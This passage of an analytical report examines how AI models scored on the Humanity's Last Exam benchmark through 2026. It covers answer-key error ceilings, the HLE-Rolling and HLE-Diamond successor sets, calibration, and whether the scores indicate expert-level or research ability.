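The organisers have said little publicly about the rising scores, and none of the four most prominent, Hendrycks, Phan, Yue and Wang, seems to have published a verdict on the forecast. Hendrycks has spoken about AI progress more generally. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models, but it would be a stretch to treat this as a comment on HLE.

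Other people's remarks are sometimes mistaken for the organisers' position. Live Science quoted Manuel Schottdorf, a University of Delaware neuroscientist who contributed a question but was not an organiser, as calling a good HLE score "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence. The organisers have never said a high score is necessary, and it's hard to see why it would be, since most intelligent people would fail the exam. The same article said the authors "categorically state" that a high score is "in no way indicative" of AGI, which is much stronger than the paper's statement that a high score "would not alone suggest" AGI.

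### Scores in 2026

An unaided model has passed 50% on the organisers' own tests. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points, in late November 2026. It was 46.4% on 1 May, according to a table from that leaderboard reproduced in a copy of Wikipedia's article on HLE. An unaided model therefore probably first passed 50% on the organisers' tests between four and eleven months after the deadline.

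| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67% |

These are the May figures. By November one more named model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, had joined the upper group at 46.1%.

That window includes August 2026, when models would have reached 50% on HLE if they had improved on it as fast as they did on MATH. Their actual path was different, though, with the odds of a right answer rising sixfold between HLE's release and November 2025 but only about twofold in the following year, from 0.6 to 1.2 right answers for each wrong one.

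Errors in the answer key explain only a little of the slowdown. They put a ceiling on scores, and a model gains less as it approaches that ceiling. If the ceiling is 85%, the top unaided model's score on the sound questions rose from 44% to 64%, and its odds of answering one correctly rose 2.3-fold. Zhai and colleagues' corrections to the text-only questions would imply a ceiling of roughly 74% if models never matched a faulty answer. Even with that ceiling, the odds rose 2.8-fold. Some of the strongest models may also be missing from the leaderboard, in which case the real slowdown was smaller.

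Scores from other sources are higher. In May 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first at 64.7%, followed by Muse Spark at 58.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2%. Muse Spark's score there is 18 points above its score on the organisers' leaderboard, so the two tests must have been run under different conditions. The higher score most likely comes from a run with tools or a setting that uses more computing power.

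HLE was not saturated in November 2026 by Akhtar and colleagues' definition. The best model on the organisers' leaderboard was 10 points ahead of the fifth, several times the margin of error, and well short of any plausible ceiling. The next five models scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, close enough to tie under Scale Labs' ranking rule. It is less clear how much room is left for a model with tools, because a score of 64.7% is about 20 points below a ceiling of 85% but only about 9 below a ceiling of 74%.

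### Replacing the original questions

The organisers have been preparing for that ceiling. They maintain HLE-Rolling, a separate copy of the exam that they keep revising, and the Center for AI Safety released a new version of it on 17 September 2026. According to Scale Labs, the Center spent a year cleaning it up with internal checks and outside experts, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a test to use once leading models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" on the original.

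This is an admission that errors will eventually limit what the original can measure, which the January 2025 forecast did not mention. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare. If the organisers replace 100 questions that a model nearly always gets right with 100 that it nearly always gets wrong, its score on a 2,500-question exam drops by almost 4 percentage points. Correcting 100 errors in the answer key, on questions the model had been answering correctly, would raise the score by about the same amount. A model could therefore score the same on both versions for different reasons, and a score on HLE-Rolling means little without the date of the version.

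Moving private questions into a public set also makes them useless for checking whether a developer trained on the public ones. In November 2026, almost two years after the release, Scale Labs still reported no scores on the private set.

Artificial Analysis, the testing company that measured Gemini 3 Pro at 37%, used to run HLE on 2,158 text-only questions. Its *AI Model Evaluations* page now labels HLE a legacy test and lists HLE-Diamond, a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions, among its current ones. HLE-Diamond is in the Center for AI Safety's Hugging Face account, so the Center at least published it and presumably helped choose the questions. Neither organisation's description gives the selection criteria.

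HLE-Diamond has a different mix of questions from HLE. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 27% include an image, about twice the share in HLE. Because HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 2 for HLE. An answer key with fewer errors may well justify the loss of precision, but a model's HLE-Diamond score can't be compared directly with its HLE score.

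Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives HLE-Diamond 10% of the weight in the company's overall index of nine tests, and gives 70% to tests in which the model works with tools. One of these has 91 business tasks that end in a document such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, and another has 70 scientific research workflows that the model carries out on a computer. This is close to the shift that the organisers said in Nature they wanted to speed up, although nothing indicates that HLE caused it. Most of these tasks have a set goal and a way of checking the result, so they are only partly open-ended.

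### Whether the top models are at expert level

The first half of the organisers' reading was that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions. This is difficult to test because they never said what counts as high. The top model scored 55%, or perhaps 64% on the sound questions. Both scores are well below the figure of about 90% that Live Science gives for human experts in their own fields, although the 90% seems too high given the errors in the answer key.

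Specialists are also usually aware of what they don't know. Models have improved at this but still fall short of specialists. GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error of 38% is less than half of o1's 83% in the Nature results, but still very large. The second-placed model on the November leaderboard had nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but a calibration error of 20% rather than 51%. So two models with the same HLE score can differ greatly in how far a user should trust their answers.

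"Expert-level" might mislead in another way. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the team could check whether a model that could do a task did it consistently.

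The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single prompts correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success within a family of prompts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models did far worse. Part of that fall is expected even if errors are independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the remaining mistakes involved visual perception, which only 14% of HLE questions require.

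None of this contradicts the organisers' claim, which was limited to the kind of question in HLE. But it is evidence against reading "expert-level" as a description of the whole model. We can safely assume that a chemist who answers graduate questions can also count mugs, but we can't assume the same of a model.

### Evidence on research ability

The creators also said that a high score alone wouldn't suggest autonomous research ability. One reason to think they were right is that a research project needs a long run of right answers, whereas an HLE question needs only one, so small error rates add up. At 97% reliability per step, with independent errors, a model would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. Researchers make mistakes too, but they usually catch them later. The calculation therefore matters most for a model that can't tell when it has gone wrong, and the large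 calibration errors on HLE suggest that many models often can't.

The evidence from mathematics points the other way. Kelly and colleagues list formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the recent advances of language models. They also mention a reported formalization in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Work on such problems is research, and it is far harder than anything in HLE.

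A mathematician who made the same progress on these problems would get full credit for research, even though the problems resemble very hard exam questions in that people chose them and stated them precisely, and a computer could check the answers. Mathematics may differ from other fields in its feedback. A proof checker can reject a bad step immediately and cheaply, whereas a laboratory experiment takes time and money and often gives an ambiguous result. If feedback is the difference, the line between what models can and can't do falls within research, not between exams and research, and "closed-ended" only roughly describes what they can do.

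The organisers' caveat is consistent with such results, partly because it rules out little. Even a high-scoring model that succeeds at research doesn't refute it.

The reliability figures and the mathematical results cannot show whether an HLE score predicts research ability. Kelly and colleagues tested models on easy tasks, not on research. The mathematical results come from particular efforts that probably used far more computing power and human guidance than a model gets on an HLE question. Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so even a strong correlation between HLE scores and research ability across many models might reflect only the models' age.

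The score may be losing what predictive value it had. In the earlier example, a high score raised an observer's estimate that a model could do research from 20% to 33%, because half of the models that couldn't do research also scored highly. Once nine in ten of those models score highly, the estimate rises only to about 22%. To find out whether HLE still has predictive value, someone would have to give the same research projects to models of similar age and cost but different HLE scores, and have judges who don't know the scores assess the work.
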